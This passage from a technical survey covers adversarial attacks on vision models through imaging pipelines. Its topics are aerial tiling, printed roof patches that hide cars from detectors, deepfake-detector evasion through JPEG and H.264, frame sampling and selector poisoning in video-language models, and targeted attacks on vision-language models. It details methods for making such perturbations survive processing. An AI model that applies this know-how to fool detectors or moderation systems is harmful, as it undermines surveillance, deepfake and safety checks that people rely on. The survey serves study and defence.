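| Becker and colleagues | DOTA (aerial) | 1,024 | 30% | 1,024 pixels |

Tiling greatly improved detection on the satellite images. One detector, FCOS, had an average precision of 2.2 on whole images. After retraining on tiles, it reached 15.8 with non-overlapping tiles and 17.1 with overlapping ones.

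When tiles overlap, the detector may find the same car in two of them. The software converts all the boxes to scene coordinates and removes duplicates, usually by non-maximum suppression. This method keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes others that overlap it too much. The usual measure of overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and Akyon and colleagues set the limit at 0.5.

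This rule can fail when a tile edge cuts through an object. Suppose one tile contains a whole truck 30 pixels long and the neighbouring tile contains only 12 pixels of it. The two boxes overlap by 12/30, or 0.4, so the system keeps both and reports two trucks. Becker and colleagues' baseline instead divides the shared area by the area of the smaller box, which gives 1 here and removes the fragment.

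Tile positions can depend on the size of the scene. *Tackling the Background Bias in Sparse Object Detection via Cropped Windows* (2021) fixes four tiles in the corners and spaces the rest evenly between them, so that each object appears uncut in at least one tile. In a scene 2,000 pixels wide, with 512-pixel tiles that overlap by at least a quarter, the tiles start at columns 0, 372, 744, 1,116 and 1,488. Trimming 100 pixels from the left edge before tiling moves the starts to columns 100, 447, 794, 1,141 and 1,488 of the original scene, so the shift shrinks from 100 pixels for the first tile to zero for the last.

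### A grid shifted by 100 pixels

Suppose an attacker computes a perturbation for one 512-pixel tile, but the analyst's grid lies 100 pixels further right and 100 pixels further down. If the analyst's tiles don't overlap, the perturbation is split across four of them.

| Where the perturbation lies | Size, pixels | Share of its area |
|---|---|---|
| The shifted tile | 412 × 412 | 64.8% |
| The tile to the left | 100 × 412 | 15.7% |
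| The tile above | 412 × 100 | 15.7% |
| The tile above and to the left | 100 × 100 | 3.8% |

About 35% of the shifted tile, along its right and lower edges, also covers ground outside the original tile. The attacker either left that ground clean or perturbed it for a different tile.

Moving a tile's edge also changes the context around an object. Suppose a car that was 110 pixels from the left edge is now 10 pixels from it. If changes to the ground beyond the new edge helped hide the car, they no longer do, because the detector processes that ground separately. When a classifier labels whole tiles, the correct label may change too, for instance if most of a stadium is now in the neighboring tile.

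The surviving part of the perturbation has also moved relative to the model's internal grid. A vision transformer that divides its input into 16-by-16-pixel squares would divide the pattern 4 pixels away from where the attacker expected, because a shift of 100 pixels is six squares plus 4 pixels. A shift of 96 pixels would have kept the pattern aligned with the grid.

It is hard to say how much this weakens the attack. If only the length of the surviving perturbation mattered, the attacker would need a perturbation 512/412 times as long, an increase of 24%. That kind of estimate roughly held for Sitawarin and colleagues' crops, but their attacks were tuned with the crop already in place. Here the surviving part was tuned to the wrong position, so 24% is probably too low.

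No published experiment seems to have shifted the tile grid or made the tiles overlap after the perturbation was finished, so all of this is geometric reasoning, not measurement. The same reasoning should apply to vision-language models that split a large picture into sub-images, such as the nine-tile system that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested, though that is also a prediction.

An attacker who expects the tile grid to shift could optimize the perturbation over random grid offsets, using expectation over transformation. This would probably recover some of the attack's lost effectiveness, so a defender who relies on shifting the grid should test against it.

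### Objects that appear in two tiles

With 512-pixel tiles and an overlap of 128 pixels, about 44% of the interior of a large scene lies in only one tile, 44% in two and 11% in four. More than half of all small objects therefore get at least two chances of detection. If the software merges boxes by non-maximum suppression, an object in an overlap is missing from the merged output only when the detector misses it in every tile that contains it.

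Suppose an attack has an 80% chance of hiding a car in any one tile. If the misses were independent, it would hide the car in both of two tiles 64% of the time and in all of four tiles 41% of the time. The misses are unlikely to be independent, because the car and the changed pixels on it are the same in each tile, so the true rate for two tiles is probably between 64% and 80%.

Overlap between tiles helps an attacker who wants to create a false detection, because fooling the detector in one tile is enough. If a perturbation makes the detector report a nonexistent vehicle in 20% of tiles, placing it where two tiles overlap raises the chance of a false detection to 36%, assuming the results in the two tiles are independent.

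The merging rule can also change the result. SAHI can add a pass over the whole scene, which gives the detector another opportunity to find large objects. Becker and colleagues' own method, SCAHI, combines the detector's raw scores before deciding on boxes, so a miss in one pass lowers the object's final score. At the middle of an overlap between two tiles, each tile contributes a quarter of the final score and the whole-scene pass contributes half. If all three give a car 0.8, its final score is 0.8. If one tile misses it, the score falls to 0.6, and if both do, to 0.4. A system that requires 0.5 would then drop a car that the whole-scene pass had scored 0.8. Becker and colleagues tested no attacks, so these figures too are calculated from their formula.

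All of these effects are stronger for a perturbation spread over the whole scene than for a local patch. A whole-scene perturbation has to work in hundreds of tiles, and more than half of its pixels have to work in two or more tiles at once. A patch on a car roof stays in the same place on the car when the grid shifts, and if the overlap between tiles is wider than the car, at least one tile contains both the car and the patch whole. Tiling alone should therefore give little protection against such patches.

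### Printed patches filmed from above

The best-known outdoor test of such patches is *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, by Du, Chen and colleagues (2021). They filmed cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres, rather than using satellites. Their results show what happens to a printed pattern when a camera records it from above. The patterns were large and plainly visible, so the test provides no evidence about faint digital changes.

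The attackers had full access to the detector, a YOLOv3 model retrained on overhead pictures of cars. One design was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.84 metres for the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. The attack lowered the detector's objectness score, its confidence that a box contains any object. While computing the patterns, the attackers randomly varied size, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise, and favoured printable colours and smooth designs.

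The table shows how far the objectness score fell. The digital columns come from patterns pasted into photographs, and the last column comes from printed patterns on or around individual cars.

| Scene and position | Digital, computed pattern | Digital, random pattern | Printed, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 71% | 29% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, around the car | 81% | 22% | 25% and 57% |
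| Car park, on the roof | 88% | 51% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

In the side street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as they had digitally. The strips around the car beat the roof patches in digital tests but did clearly worse on the street, with their effect dropping from 81% to 25%. The digital figure averages the fall in score for each car, while the physical one compares average scores across separate videos, but this slight difference in measurement can't explain so large a drop. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that small placement errors and changes in viewpoint disturb the strips' position relative to the car, whereas a roof patch stays attached to it.

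A lower score also doesn't always hide the car. The cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without patches, so a 25% fall leaves a score of around 0.7, still above the 0.5 threshold that Du and colleagues used to label their images.

They didn't print any random patterns, so nobody knows how much of the outdoor effect came from simply covering the roof. It could be a lot. Woo and Lee repeated the digital tests, and in theirs a random roof pattern cut mean average precision from 56% to 20%, while the computed pattern cut it to 6%. (They shrank each picture to 256 by 256 pixels instead of tiling it. Their table of physical results comes from Du and colleagues, so it isn't a second outdoor test.)

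Du and colleagues filmed in sun and shade, but they only simulated snow, rain, fog and autumn colours. In the side street, the light made no consistent difference. The roof patch lowered the score of a grey car by 75% in both conditions, and that of a white car by 72% in the sun and 80% in the shade. In the car park, the strongest result came from a blue car in the shade and the two weaker ones from other cars in the sun, so the effect of the lighting can't be separated from that of the car.

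Adding simulated weather while computing the patch did not help it lower scores. On side-street pictures with simulated weather, the roof patch trained for it lowered scores by 56% and the ordinary one by 62%. Woo and Lee found the same with this measure and concluded that weather training is unnecessary. But their precision figures favour the weather-trained patches in all six comparisons. For the roof patch in clear conditions, for example, precision was 4.1% with weather training and 6.0% without. Du and colleagues' precision results had favoured the patches trained without weather, so the question is still open.

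Resolution is the main obstacle to applying these attacks to images from satellites or high-flying aircraft. At the Minnesota survey's captured resolution of 30 centimetres, the roof patch would be about 4 by 3 pixels. In the delivered sheets it would be about 2 by 1.4 pixels, and a strip 20 centimetres wide would be a third of a pixel. Hardly any of the printed pattern would remain, so an attacker would have to cover much larger objects or much more ground. Du and colleagues present their results as evidence of a threat to satellite imagery, but a test from 60 metres is not enough to support that claim.

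Researchers have since tested defences on similar footage. *ARMOR* (2026) is a defence based on further training. In one sample picture, a detector using it still found cars with an average confidence of 0.62, despite roof patches designed to beat the defence.

### Benchmarks for overhead images

Larger comparisons test more models but mostly leave out the imaging chain. Mei and colleagues tested 23 classifiers on AID, a set of 10,000 Google Earth pictures in 30 categories, using five kinds of faint digital attack. AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, reduced every classifier's accuracy to less than 0.05% when it had access to the weights. The fast method was much weaker, leaving most classifiers above 50% accuracy at its lowest strength and below 30% at higher strengths.

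Transfer attacks, which use perturbations computed on one classifier against another, did worse. At low strength, fast-method perturbations had almost no effect on other classifiers, and perturbations transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers. So overhead classifiers are no safer than ordinary ones when the attacker has the weights, but they are considerably harder to attack without the weights, even before the image undergoes any processing.

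The benchmark tested its 20 detectors only against visible patches. For the physical tests, Mei and colleagues photographed 18 model aircraft at 1:400 scale, which makes a 40-metre airliner 10 centimetres long. Patches that filled the background around the aircraft worked best, and ten detectors recognised none of the aircraft when the patch had been computed for them. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) reports that patches cut average precision by up to 87.9% on a known detector and up to 85.5% on an unknown one. Its physical tests also used scaled-down scenes.

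Mei and colleagues tested four kinds of random noise, plus rain, snow and fog, each at five strengths, but not compression or resampling. They tested these disturbances separately from the attacks, so the results don't show whether a perturbation survives fog or sensor noise. For the detection tests, they cut the DOTA images into tiles of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels before adding any noise. Anything added after tiling fits its tile exactly, but a perturbation in a stored scene would do so only if the attacker had guessed where the tile boundaries would fall.

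## Video compression and frame sampling

Drones and surveillance cameras mostly deliver video, which passes through a codec and a frame sampler before it reaches a model. Either step can alter or remove the perturbation the attacker computed.

### Frames stored as corrections

The simplest video codec, Motion JPEG, saves every frame as a separate JPEG, so its effect on a perturbation depends only on the frame that contains it.

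H.264, the codec in many MP4 files, uses similarities between neighbouring frames to compress video. It is an international standard, published as ITU-T Recommendation H.264 and ISO/IEC 14496-10. NATO's motion imagery standard, STANAG 4609, and the US Motion Imagery Standards Profile both provide for H.264 and its successor, H.265, so anyone testing military video is likely to encounter one of them.

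An H.264 encoder stores an occasional frame whole. It divides most other frames into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels or smaller and looks for a similar block in a frame it has already encoded. It stores the shift between the two blocks, subtracts the old block from the new one, and applies a transform and rounding, much like JPEG's, only to the difference. The old block comes from the decoded version of the earlier frame, so it includes whatever remains of that frame's perturbation after rounding.

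In a still scene, let $d_t$ be the perturbation in the current frame and $\hat d_{t-1}$ the one left in the decoded previous frame. The encoder then has to store roughly

$$r_t \approx d_t - \hat d_{t-1}.$$

If the perturbation stays the same from frame to frame, the encoder has almost nothing to store, and the decoder still reproduces the perturbation in every frame. If the attacker computes an unrelated perturbation of the same magnitude for each frame, the difference between consecutive perturbations is about 1.4 times as large as either one, and the encoder must use data to encode it each time.

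Suppose a coefficient is zero in the clean video and the perturbation adds 16 to it in the first frame. With a rounding step of 20, the decoder gets 20. The table shows what it gets in the second frame.

| Perturbation in the second frame | Difference to store | Decoded value, step 20 | Decoded value, step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16 | −4 | +20 | +20 |
| −16 | −36 | −20 | +20 |

The steady perturbation survives at either quantization step and adds no data to encode. The one that changes sign survives only with the finer step, because the coarser step rounds the difference to zero and the model receives a perturbation with the opposite sign to the one the attacker computed. An encoder with a fixed data rate uses coarser steps when detail is hard to predict, so a flickering perturbation can make the encoder more likely to remove it.

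Perturbations can also carry over from one frame to another. If only one frame is perturbed and the encoder predicts the next frame from it, the encoder has to store a correction to remove the perturbation. Where that correction rounds to zero, some of the perturbation remains, possibly until the next frame that is stored whole. H.264 can also predict a frame from the average of an earlier and a later one. If those two have unrelated perturbations and the correction rounds to zero, the frame between them gets half of each.

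When the camera or an object moves, the shifted blocks carry the old perturbation along with the picture content. The cheapest perturbation to keep is therefore one that moves with the scene. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAVALRY-V*, an attack on models that answer questions about video, measured this property with the score

$$1 - \frac{\lVert W(d_{t-1}) - d_t \rVert}{\lVert d_t \rVert},$$

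where $W$ shifts the previous perturbation according to the motion in the video. A score of 1 means that the perturbation follows the motion exactly. Theirs scored 0.84, so the part that H.264 would have to store anew is only about 16% as long as the perturbation. For random noise the score was −0.53, close to the −0.41 one would expect from unrelated patterns of equal length.

Two competing attacks scored −4.07 and −5.99, which Zhang and colleagues take to mean that the perturbations move against the video. That seems unlikely, because a score of −5.99 requires the previous perturbation to be at least six times as long as the current one, and this can't be true frame after frame. A few frames with almost no perturbation may have dominated the average. Zhang and colleagues report no test with a codec, so it remains a prediction that their perturbation would survive H.264 better than one that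 flickers.

### Fake faces through two codecs

The most useful source of measurements with real codecs is *Adversarial Deepfakes*, a 2021 study by Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues. They perturbed fake videos to make deepfake detectors, models that label a face in a video real or fake, label them real. They used 70 clips from each of four face-manipulation methods and attacked two detectors, XceptionNet and MesoNet. Both detectors classify each frame separately, after software has found, cropped and resized the face.

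The researchers had the detectors' weights and computed a separate perturbation for every frame, with a bound of 16/255. The ordinary version of the attack ignored compression. The robust version used expectation over transformation, averaging over random blur, noise, shifts and resizing at each step. The table gives the share of frames that the detector labelled real. The last column gives the largest change in each frame, averaged over all frames, in steps out of 255.

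| Detector and attack | Uncompressed | Each frame saved as JPEG | Largest change, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| XceptionNet, ordinary | 99.9% | 58.5% | 1.0 |
| XceptionNet, robust | 99.9% | 98.2% | 3.3 |
| MesoNet, ordinary | 98.2% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
| MesoNet, robust | 99.7% | 99.5% | 6.4 |

The ordinary attack stopped as soon as it had fooled the detector, which on XceptionNet usually took a change of about one step. JPEG removed many of these perturbations, which is not surprising given how small they were. The result also depended heavily on the method used to make the fake. After compression, XceptionNet labelled 43% of the perturbed frames from two of the methods as real, but 95% of those from a third, NeuralTextures. XceptionNet is also least accurate on unperturbed NeuralTextures fakes (92%, against about 97% for the others), so perhaps those frames were already closer to passing as real.

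MesoNet's figures warrant more caution because the success rate counts every frame labelled real, including any that MesoNet would have got wrong without an attack. Its published accuracy on this collection ranges from 77% to 90%, so some of the apparent survival may be ordinary error.

Averaging over transformations clearly helps, but less than the table suggests, because the robust perturbations were also more than three times as large as the ordinary ones. Hussain and colleagues also compared the two attacks at equal size, with a largest change of about 2 steps. They don't name the detector, but the uncompressed figures match XceptionNet's. After JPEG, the ordinary attack succeeded on 74.7% of frames and the robust one on 85.0%. So doubling the size of the ordinary perturbation raised its success by 16 points, and averaging at the same size added 10. The remaining 13 points, up to 98.2%,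 came with a further increase in size.

JPEG was not among the transformations in the average, but Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues report in their 2020 preprint that blur, noise and resizing were enough in practice to protect a perturbation against it. That fits the results for single images, since all three operations penalise perturbations that depend on very fine detail.

In both versions, the text gives the robust attack's success rates after JPEG as 98.07% and 99.83%, but the tables give 98.23% and 99.50%. The table figures are the ones to use because they equal the averages of the four rows above them.

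Hussain and colleagues compressed the robustly perturbed videos with H.264. At the strongest compression they tried (a setting of 40), XceptionNet still labelled 80.4% of frames real and MesoNet 90.5%. The perturbations had been computed frame by frame, without accounting for prediction between frames, so H.264 evidently does not remove all such perturbations. But this is weaker evidence of survival than it looks. If the setting is the standard's rounding parameter, as the paper describes it, 40 corresponds to a rounding step of 64. A perturbation of 3.3 grey levels, all in one 8-by-8 wave pattern, changes that pattern's coefficient by about 26. That is less than half a step, so rounding would erase the change wherever the coefficient would otherwise have been zero.

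Some of the perturbation may have survived because the coefficients were already close to a rounding threshold. Heavy compression could also have hidden the traces that identify a fake, which would make the frames look real even without the attack. The paper gives no figure for unperturbed fakes at this setting, so these two explanations cannot be separated. The researchers also did not test the ordinary attack with H.264, so it is unclear how much the averaging helped there.

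Attackers without the detector's weights were less successful. They estimated the gradient from the detector's outputs, and their perturbations were much larger, with the largest change averaging 11 to 16 steps. After JPEG compression, the ordinary version of this attack succeeded on 63.7% of frames against XceptionNet and the robust version on 83.9%. Both versions succeeded on 78% against MesoNet. The robust version needed 2,153 queries per frame, or about 650,000 for a ten-second clip at 30 frames a second, which any service that limits its users' queries would notice.

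The published version adds a detector that examines seven frames together, spaced a fifteenth of a second apart. It recognised 91.7% of the fake sequences when they were unperturbed.

| Attack on the seven-frame detector | Uncompressed | Each frame saved as JPEG | Largest change, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with the weights | 100% | 77.7% | 9.4 |
| Robust, with the weights | 100% | 100% | 15.0 |
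| Ordinary, by queries | 88.0% | 24.4% | 15.6 |
| Robust, by queries | 88.2% | 51.0% | 15.8 |

A detector that judged several frames together had some protection against an attacker who could only query it. An attacker who had its weights could still fool it every time, but needed larger perturbations than against the frame-by-frame detectors. The perturbation sizes aren't strictly comparable because the videos came from a different dataset.

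### Sixteen frames out of 3,600

Video-language models, which give text answers to questions about a video, rarely examine every frame, though a deepfake detector may. Most of them sample only a few evenly spaced frames, such as 8, 16 or 32, to save computation, according to *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025).

A two-minute clip at 30 frames a second has 3,600 frames. If the sampler takes 16 evenly spaced frames, including the first and last, they are about 240 frames, or 8 seconds, apart. The model never receives the other 99.6% of the frames. The gaps grow with the length of the recording, so 16 frames from an hour of footage are four minutes apart.

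If the sampler takes $K$ frames and the attacker has perturbed a share $p$ of the video without knowing which frames it will take, the expected number of perturbed frames in the sample is

$$E = Kp.$$

If a model samples 16 frames from a video in which 10% of the frames are perturbed, it receives an average of 1.6 perturbed frames. The arrangement of the perturbed frames hardly changes this average, but it changes how much the number varies from one video to the next.

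| Frames perturbed | Expected number in the sample | Chance of none | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 in one block, placed at random | 1.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 360 scattered at random | 1.6 | 18% | 21% |
| All 3,600 | 16 | 0% | 100% |

The 12-second block is longer than the gap between sampled frames, so it always contains one or two of them. The average is slightly below 1.6 because a randomly placed block seldom reaches the first or last frame of the video, both of which the sampler always takes. A block shorter than the gap can fall between two sampled frames, and a two-second block would do so about three times in four.

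When frames are sampled at regular intervals, the result can depend on the starting frame. If an attacker perturbs every tenth frame and the sampler takes every 240th, the sample will contain either almost only perturbed frames or almost none, because 240 is a multiple of ten. A tester who tries only one starting frame could conclude that the attack always works or that it never does.

These numbers are not success rates. One perturbed frame in 16 might change the answer to a question about a number plate that is legible only in that frame. It would probably matter less for a question about what the people in the clip are doing, because the other 15 frames also show that.

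An attacker who knows which 16 frames a model samples could perturb only those, but this advantage would not carry over to another model. A model that samples 32 evenly spaced frames from the same clip would share only the first and last frames with that set, so its other 30 would be clean, except for traces of the perturbation that the codec might spread to a few of them.

### When the selector is a model

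Some samplers select frames by content rather than position. Zhang and colleagues note that some models select frames by detecting scene changes and others use learned measures of importance, and they warn that perturbing only certain frames may therefore fail. *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes two content-based methods. One samples densely and then discards frames that look too much alike. The other scores each candidate frame for its relevance to the user's question, often with a smaller vision-language model, and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

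The arithmetic above doesn't apply when a system selects frames by their relevance to the question, because a frame's chance of being sampled then depends on what it contains. All 16 frames might come from the 12 seconds that the attacker perturbed if the question concerns that block, or none might if it concerns something else.

Sampling frames at even intervals is crude, but the image content cannot affect which frames are chosen. When a model selects frames by scoring their relevance, an attacker can try to mislead that model as well as the one that answers the question. *PoisonVID*, a 2025 attack that Zhu and colleagues discuss, showed that such selectors can be made to omit the frames that matter. Testers therefore have to check which frames the selector kept, since a wrong answer may come from a model that worked correctly on the wrong frames.

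### Perturbing every frame

Zhang and colleagues avoid the sampling problem by perturbing the whole video. Computing a perturbation step by step for thousands of frames would take too long, so they trained a neural network to produce one for any frame in a single pass. They trained it against a small open model, InternVL-2.5-1B, with a perturbation bound of 16/255, then tested the perturbations as transfer attacks on other models.

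The test was MMBench-Video, a set of questions about clips of 30 seconds to 6 minutes. Another language model graded the answers. The middle column of the table gives the scores for X-Transfer, an earlier attack that adds the same pattern to every frame of every video.

| Model | Clean video | X-Transfer | CAVALRY-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 8B | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.42 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
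| QwenVL-2.5 7B | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Aria | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.50 |
| LLaVA-Video 7B | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.70 |

Scores fell on all seven models, but only by 6% to 14%. The paper's claimed 22.8% average improvement compares the size of these falls with those from the best earlier attack on each model. It does not mean that the models answered 22.8% more questions wrongly. The effect may be limited because models can answer some questions without the video. In one of the paper's examples, a model under attack misidentified the make of a car but still explained non-Newtonian fluids correctly, presumably because that question didn't depend on the video.

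The fixed pattern achieved almost four fifths of CAVALRY-V's total effect. Its advantage in a video system is that it is the same whichever frames the sampler takes. In a still scene, H.264 would have almost nothing to store after the first frame. In a moving scene, the pattern would be harder to predict because it stays in place while the picture moves. This difference between still and moving scenes has not yet been tested with a codec.

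The table has no row for random noise of the same size, so some of the fall could be ordinary damage to the picture. This is less of a worry because Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Protecting Your Video Content* that random noise with the same bound hardly changed the captions that three other video-language models wrote.

### Halving the resolution

Liu and colleagues designed their perturbations for people who don't want companies to caption their videos automatically and use them as training data. Two of their methods, called Ramblings, make the captioning model write a wrong caption. The other two, called Mutes, make it stop early, either after a few words (Mute-S) or before the first one (Mute-N). They computed all four using the model's weights and a perturbation bound of 16/255.

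The researchers then tested shrinking the video from 224 to 112 pixels a side. This removes three quarters of the pixels, so at least three quarters of the dimensions lie in the null space. They included the shrinking and a subsequent enlargement when they computed the perturbation, which makes this a chain-aware attack. The first two rows of the table give the caption's similarity to the video's caption in the original dataset, where lower means more protection. The third row gives the average caption length, and the last gives the share of empty captions.

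| Method and measure | Clean video | Perturbed | Perturbed, then halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambling-F, similarity | 0.788 | 0.583 | 0.608 |
| Rambling-L, similarity | 0.788 | 0.609 | 0.622 |
| Mute-S, length | 204 | 12 | 32 |
| Mute-N, empty captions | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The Ramblings kept about nine tenths of their effect, and Mute-N lost none. Smoothing the video with an averaging filter gave similar results when the filter was also included in computing the perturbations. Liu and colleagues don't report how well perturbations computed without the shrinking would have worked, so the experiment shows that an attacker who knows about the shrinking can succeed, but not how much that knowledge helps.

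They call the halving "compression", but it involves no lossy codec. In another test, they converted the videos from one file format to another, and every score stayed exactly the same. This was inevitable because the conversion used FFV1, a lossless codec, so the test doesn't show how H.264 would affect the scores.

The experiment does not test frame sampling either, because the researchers cut each video down to 8 frames beforehand, at 5 frames a second, so each clip lasted less than two seconds. A perturbation for a longer recording would have to cover every frame the sampler might take.

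Tests at smaller bounds give some idea of what a chain that weakens perturbations might do. Mute-N produced empty captions for all videos at a bound of 16/255, for 79% at 8/255, for 10% at 4/255 and for none at 2/255. Rambling-F declined far more gradually, and at 2/255 it still lowered the similarity from 0.788 to 0.677, more than half of its effect at the largest bound. The researchers computed a new perturbation for each bound, so they did not test what happens when an existing one is weakened. But the results suggest that a codec that cut every perturbation to a quarter of its strength could make Mute-N useless and leave Rambling-F partly effective.

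Mute-N also depends on the question. The researchers computed it for "What is this video about?" and then asked the model to describe the video in detail. Only 19% of the captions were empty, down from 100%, though Mute-S and the Ramblings still worked. A system that selects frames by relevance would make the attack harder still, because a new question would also change which frames the model receives.

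### Cleaning the frames after selection

Many of the defences in earlier sections, such as total-variation smoothing, quilting and diffusion purification, process images the system has already received, which in a video-language model would be the sampled frames. Zhu and colleagues asked whether such defences help when the weakness lies in how the system selects and condenses the video.

The attacks in their study add harmful material that a person watching the video would plainly notice, and they succeed if the model does not report it. This makes them different from the adversarial perturbations discussed so far. In some cases, which the researchers call omission, few or none of the frames with the material reach the model. In others, which they call suppression, the material is present in every frame but is lost inside the model.

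The experiment tested all 825 combinations of five models, eleven defences, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content (violence, crime and pornography). In the vast majority of combinations, the system detected the harmful material in fewer than 10% of cases. Of the four things the researchers varied, the choice of defence mattered least. The model mattered more, and a few models accounted for most of the improvement.

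A defence $g$ applied after sampling computes $g(S)$, where $S$ is the set of sampled frames. No function of $S$ can recover a frame that is not in it, so if the sampler omits every harmful frame, the defence has no harmful content to work with. It can use only the occasional harmful frame that the sampler happens to take.

The results for suppression are more informative because every sampled frame contained the evidence, yet detection still failed broadly. Video-language models condense each frame into a limited number of tokens, the units that the language model processes, and this discards small details. Zhu and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the condensing step, and concluded that this step had lost the evidence. A purifier in front of the model can't prevent that loss. It might worsen the loss if it smooths the details further, but that would need a separate test.

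One of the eleven defences, VideoPure, was made for video. It removes perturbations from neighbouring frames together, using the motion between them as a guide. It did no better than the others because the sampled frames were 8 seconds apart. A car in one frame may have left the scene by the next, so there is no motion to follow. Running such a defence before sampling would preserve the motion, but would require processing thousands of frames instead of 16.

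The study's attacks contained no ordinary perturbations, so it provides little evidence about whether these defences would remove one from a sampled frame. It does show that a good score on perturbed images is no evidence that a video system will detect what its cameras recorded.

Zhu and colleagues recommend, among other changes, samplers that guarantee a minimum coverage of the video. To be sure of including a frame from any two-second event, a sampler needs 61 evenly spaced frames from a two-minute clip instead of 16, and about 1,800 from an hour of footage. Denser sampling would make it harder to hide an event between samples, but it would not help against a perturbation in every frame, because the additional frames would be perturbed too.

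## Vision-language models after ordinary image processing

A single photograph given to a vision-language model doesn't go through frame sampling, but software still resizes it, and it may already have been saved as a JPEG. In tests, the effect of these steps on adversarial attacks has ranged from almost none to almost complete destruction of the attack.

### From a picture to words

Most of these models have three parts, described by Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*: a visual encoder, a projector and a language model. (This is a different Cao from the one whose team studied frame sampling.)

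Software first resizes the picture to the encoder's input size and normalises it. The encoder, usually a vision transformer, divides the picture into square patches. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 patches if each patch is 14 pixels a side. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, then mixes in information from the other patches over many layers.

The projector converts these lists into tokens for the language model. A linear projector makes one token per patch. The Q-Former, another common type, has 32 learned queries that each gather information from the whole image, so 256 patches become 32 tokens. The language model combines the image tokens with the user's question and produces an answer one token at a time.

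Many developers take the image encoder from a public model such as CLIP, which was trained to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption. An attacker can therefore download an encoder close or identical to the one in a target system without access to the rest of that system.

### How an attacker chooses the answer

The attacks in this section are mostly targeted, which means that the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. With all the weights, the attacker can look for

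$$\max_d\ \log P(y \mid x+d,\ q), \qquad |d_i| \leq \epsilon,$$

where $q$ is the user's question and $y$ the text the attacker wants. The gradient runs back from the words through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels.

Without the weights, the attacker can use a substitute encoder $E$ and a picture $t$ that shows what the model should report:

$$\max_d\ \cos\big(E(x+d),\ E(t)\big), \qquad |d_i| \leq \epsilon.$$

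The cosine measures how closely the two outputs point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. If the target's own encoder encodes the perturbed picture much as the substitute does, the language model that receives its output will describe $t$ instead of $x$. Some attacks use a caption instead of a target picture.

Neither formula includes JPEG, resizing or anything else that happens before the encoder. Both attacks are chain-unaware unless the attacker adds those steps.

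### Noise, rounding and filtering

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026), in *Seeing No Evil*, report that one attack on the model Qwen-VL succeeded 92% of the time on unprocessed pictures. The success rate fell to 6% after JPEG compression at quality 90, and to 10% after they shrank the pictures to 0.9 of their size and enlarged them again. It was 91% after mild random noise (a standard deviation of about 5 grey levels) and 19% after stronger noise (about 13).

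The effects of independent noise mostly cancel out, whereas JPEG's rounding removes fine patterns that were almost absent from the clean picture. The amount of change does not explain the results. If the rounding errors are spread evenly, JPEG at quality 90 with the standard quantization table changes brightness by about 4 grey levels root-mean-square, slightly less than the mild noise did.

Shrinking an image is a linear operation, and an image reduced to 0.9 of its original width and height keeps 81% as many pixels, so at least 19% of the original dimensions lie in the null space. A perturbation spread evenly over all dimensions would lose only a tenth of its length that way. Interpolation weakens it further, mostly in the finest patterns. A fall from 92% to 10% therefore suggests that the perturbation relied on very fine detail, or on an exact arrangement of pixel values that slight filtering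 could disturb. Kurakin and colleagues suspected such an arrangement in 2016 and called it "subtle co-adaptations".

The stronger noise stopped most of the attacks, which the linear estimate for sensor noise would not have predicted.

### A transfer attack through JPEG and two purifiers

Cao and colleagues wanted to change a model's answer to one question, such as what colour a coat is, without affecting its answers about the rest of the picture. They computed the perturbation on an encoder and a partly trained Q-Former, with a bound of 8/255. They tested the attack on 1,065 pictures with questions that all five target models had answered correctly, and counted it as a success if the model gave the chosen wrong answer.

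The paper calls this a black-box attack, but for the open models, the substitute model used the same encoder as the target. The perturbation therefore had to transfer only to a different projector and language model, which is considerably easier than transferring to an unknown encoder.

The table shows the success rates after four kinds of processing. NRP is a neural network trained to remove perturbations, and DiffPure is a form of diffusion purification.

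| Model | Unprocessed | Fewer bits per pixel | JPEG | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 83.3% | 81.9% | 22.2% | 15.8% | 6.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 85.8% | 84.0% | 21.0% | 16.5% | 6.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66.9% | 64.4% | 17.9% | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| LLaVA | 65.5% | 54.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52.4% | 40.4% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 6.6% |

In Cao and colleagues' table, their attack beat its rivals under every kind of processing, though its success rate was usually low. Their conclusion that it "remains effective under various defense strategies" is fair for bit reduction. However, JPEG compression, at a quality they don't state, cut the success rate by about 73% to 82%, and the purifiers cut it further.

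Reducing an image's bit depth rounds individual pixel values, which leaves a perturbation's average strength intact. JPEG compression also rounds numbers, but it erases most small changes to fine patterns.

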